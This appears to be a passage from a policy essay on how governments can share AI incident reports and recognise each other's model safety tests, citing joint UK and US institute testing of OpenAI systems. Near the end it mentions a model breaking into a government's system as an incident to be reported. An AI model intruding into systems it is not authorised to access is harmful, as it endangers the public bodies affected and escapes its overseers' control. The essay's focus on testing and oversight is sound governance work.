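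The weakness is that the designated federal rule doesn't have to require developers to report to California. Under the FRONTIER Act's opt-in, the state's attorney general would get a copy and need to pass it to the emergency office. A shared form could solve this more generally. A developer that sent one report within 72 hours of first discovering an incident would meet the deadlines in California, New York and the EU. The form should also go to the authorities in the country where the affected system is. Authorities would have to agree on confidentiality first, because a developer will write less if any recipient might have to publish the report.

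Mutual recognition of tests means that authorities accept each other's results instead of repeating the tests. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done this with chemicals since 1981. They accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and passed inspections, but each country still decides whether to allow the chemical. This is a good approach for AI, because Britain could accept an American measurement of a model's hacking skill without accepting the American view of how much risk is tolerable.

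Governments will find it difficult to recognize each other's test results when the methods are secret. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) that the US federal testing rulebook is private. While it stays private, other governments can't tell what passing the US tests means. American officials could show the methods to cleared British testers, but would find it harder to share them with all 27 EU members.

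When authorities accept each other's test results, one authority's mistake can also spread to all the others. If two institutes each have a 60% chance of finding a serious fault, and their methods differ enough that the chances are independent, at least one will find it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). If the second institute runs the same tasks in the same way, it will probably miss the same faults, and the chance stays near 60%. Authorities should therefore accept each other's routine measurements and use the time they save to run different tests.

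OpenAI's work with the two institutes in 2025 came close to this. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August, using non-public prototypes and models without guardrails, according to CyberScoop. CAISI looked for ways to hijack OpenAI's agent. Shared methods make it easier to divide tests like this and still compare the results. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to develop shared datasets and testing workflows with American government scientists, and signed a similar agreement with UK AISI.

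The institutes also test some models together, as the American and British ones did with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. A joint team can agree in advance who covers which danger, and can test a suspicious result while both institutes still have access to the model. Britain wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, but Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". For now, practical agreements between testers are therefore more likely to succeed than a treaty.

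Institutes could check for duplicated work by recording which of them first found each fault. If two institutes test every model for a month and the second never finds anything new, it should change its tests or accept the first one's results. Regulators could look for gaps by exchanging lists of incidents every three months. If one authority knows that a model broke into a government's system and that government does not, the reporting system has failed, even if the developer met every deadline. This could easily have happened with Australia's Medicare portal.
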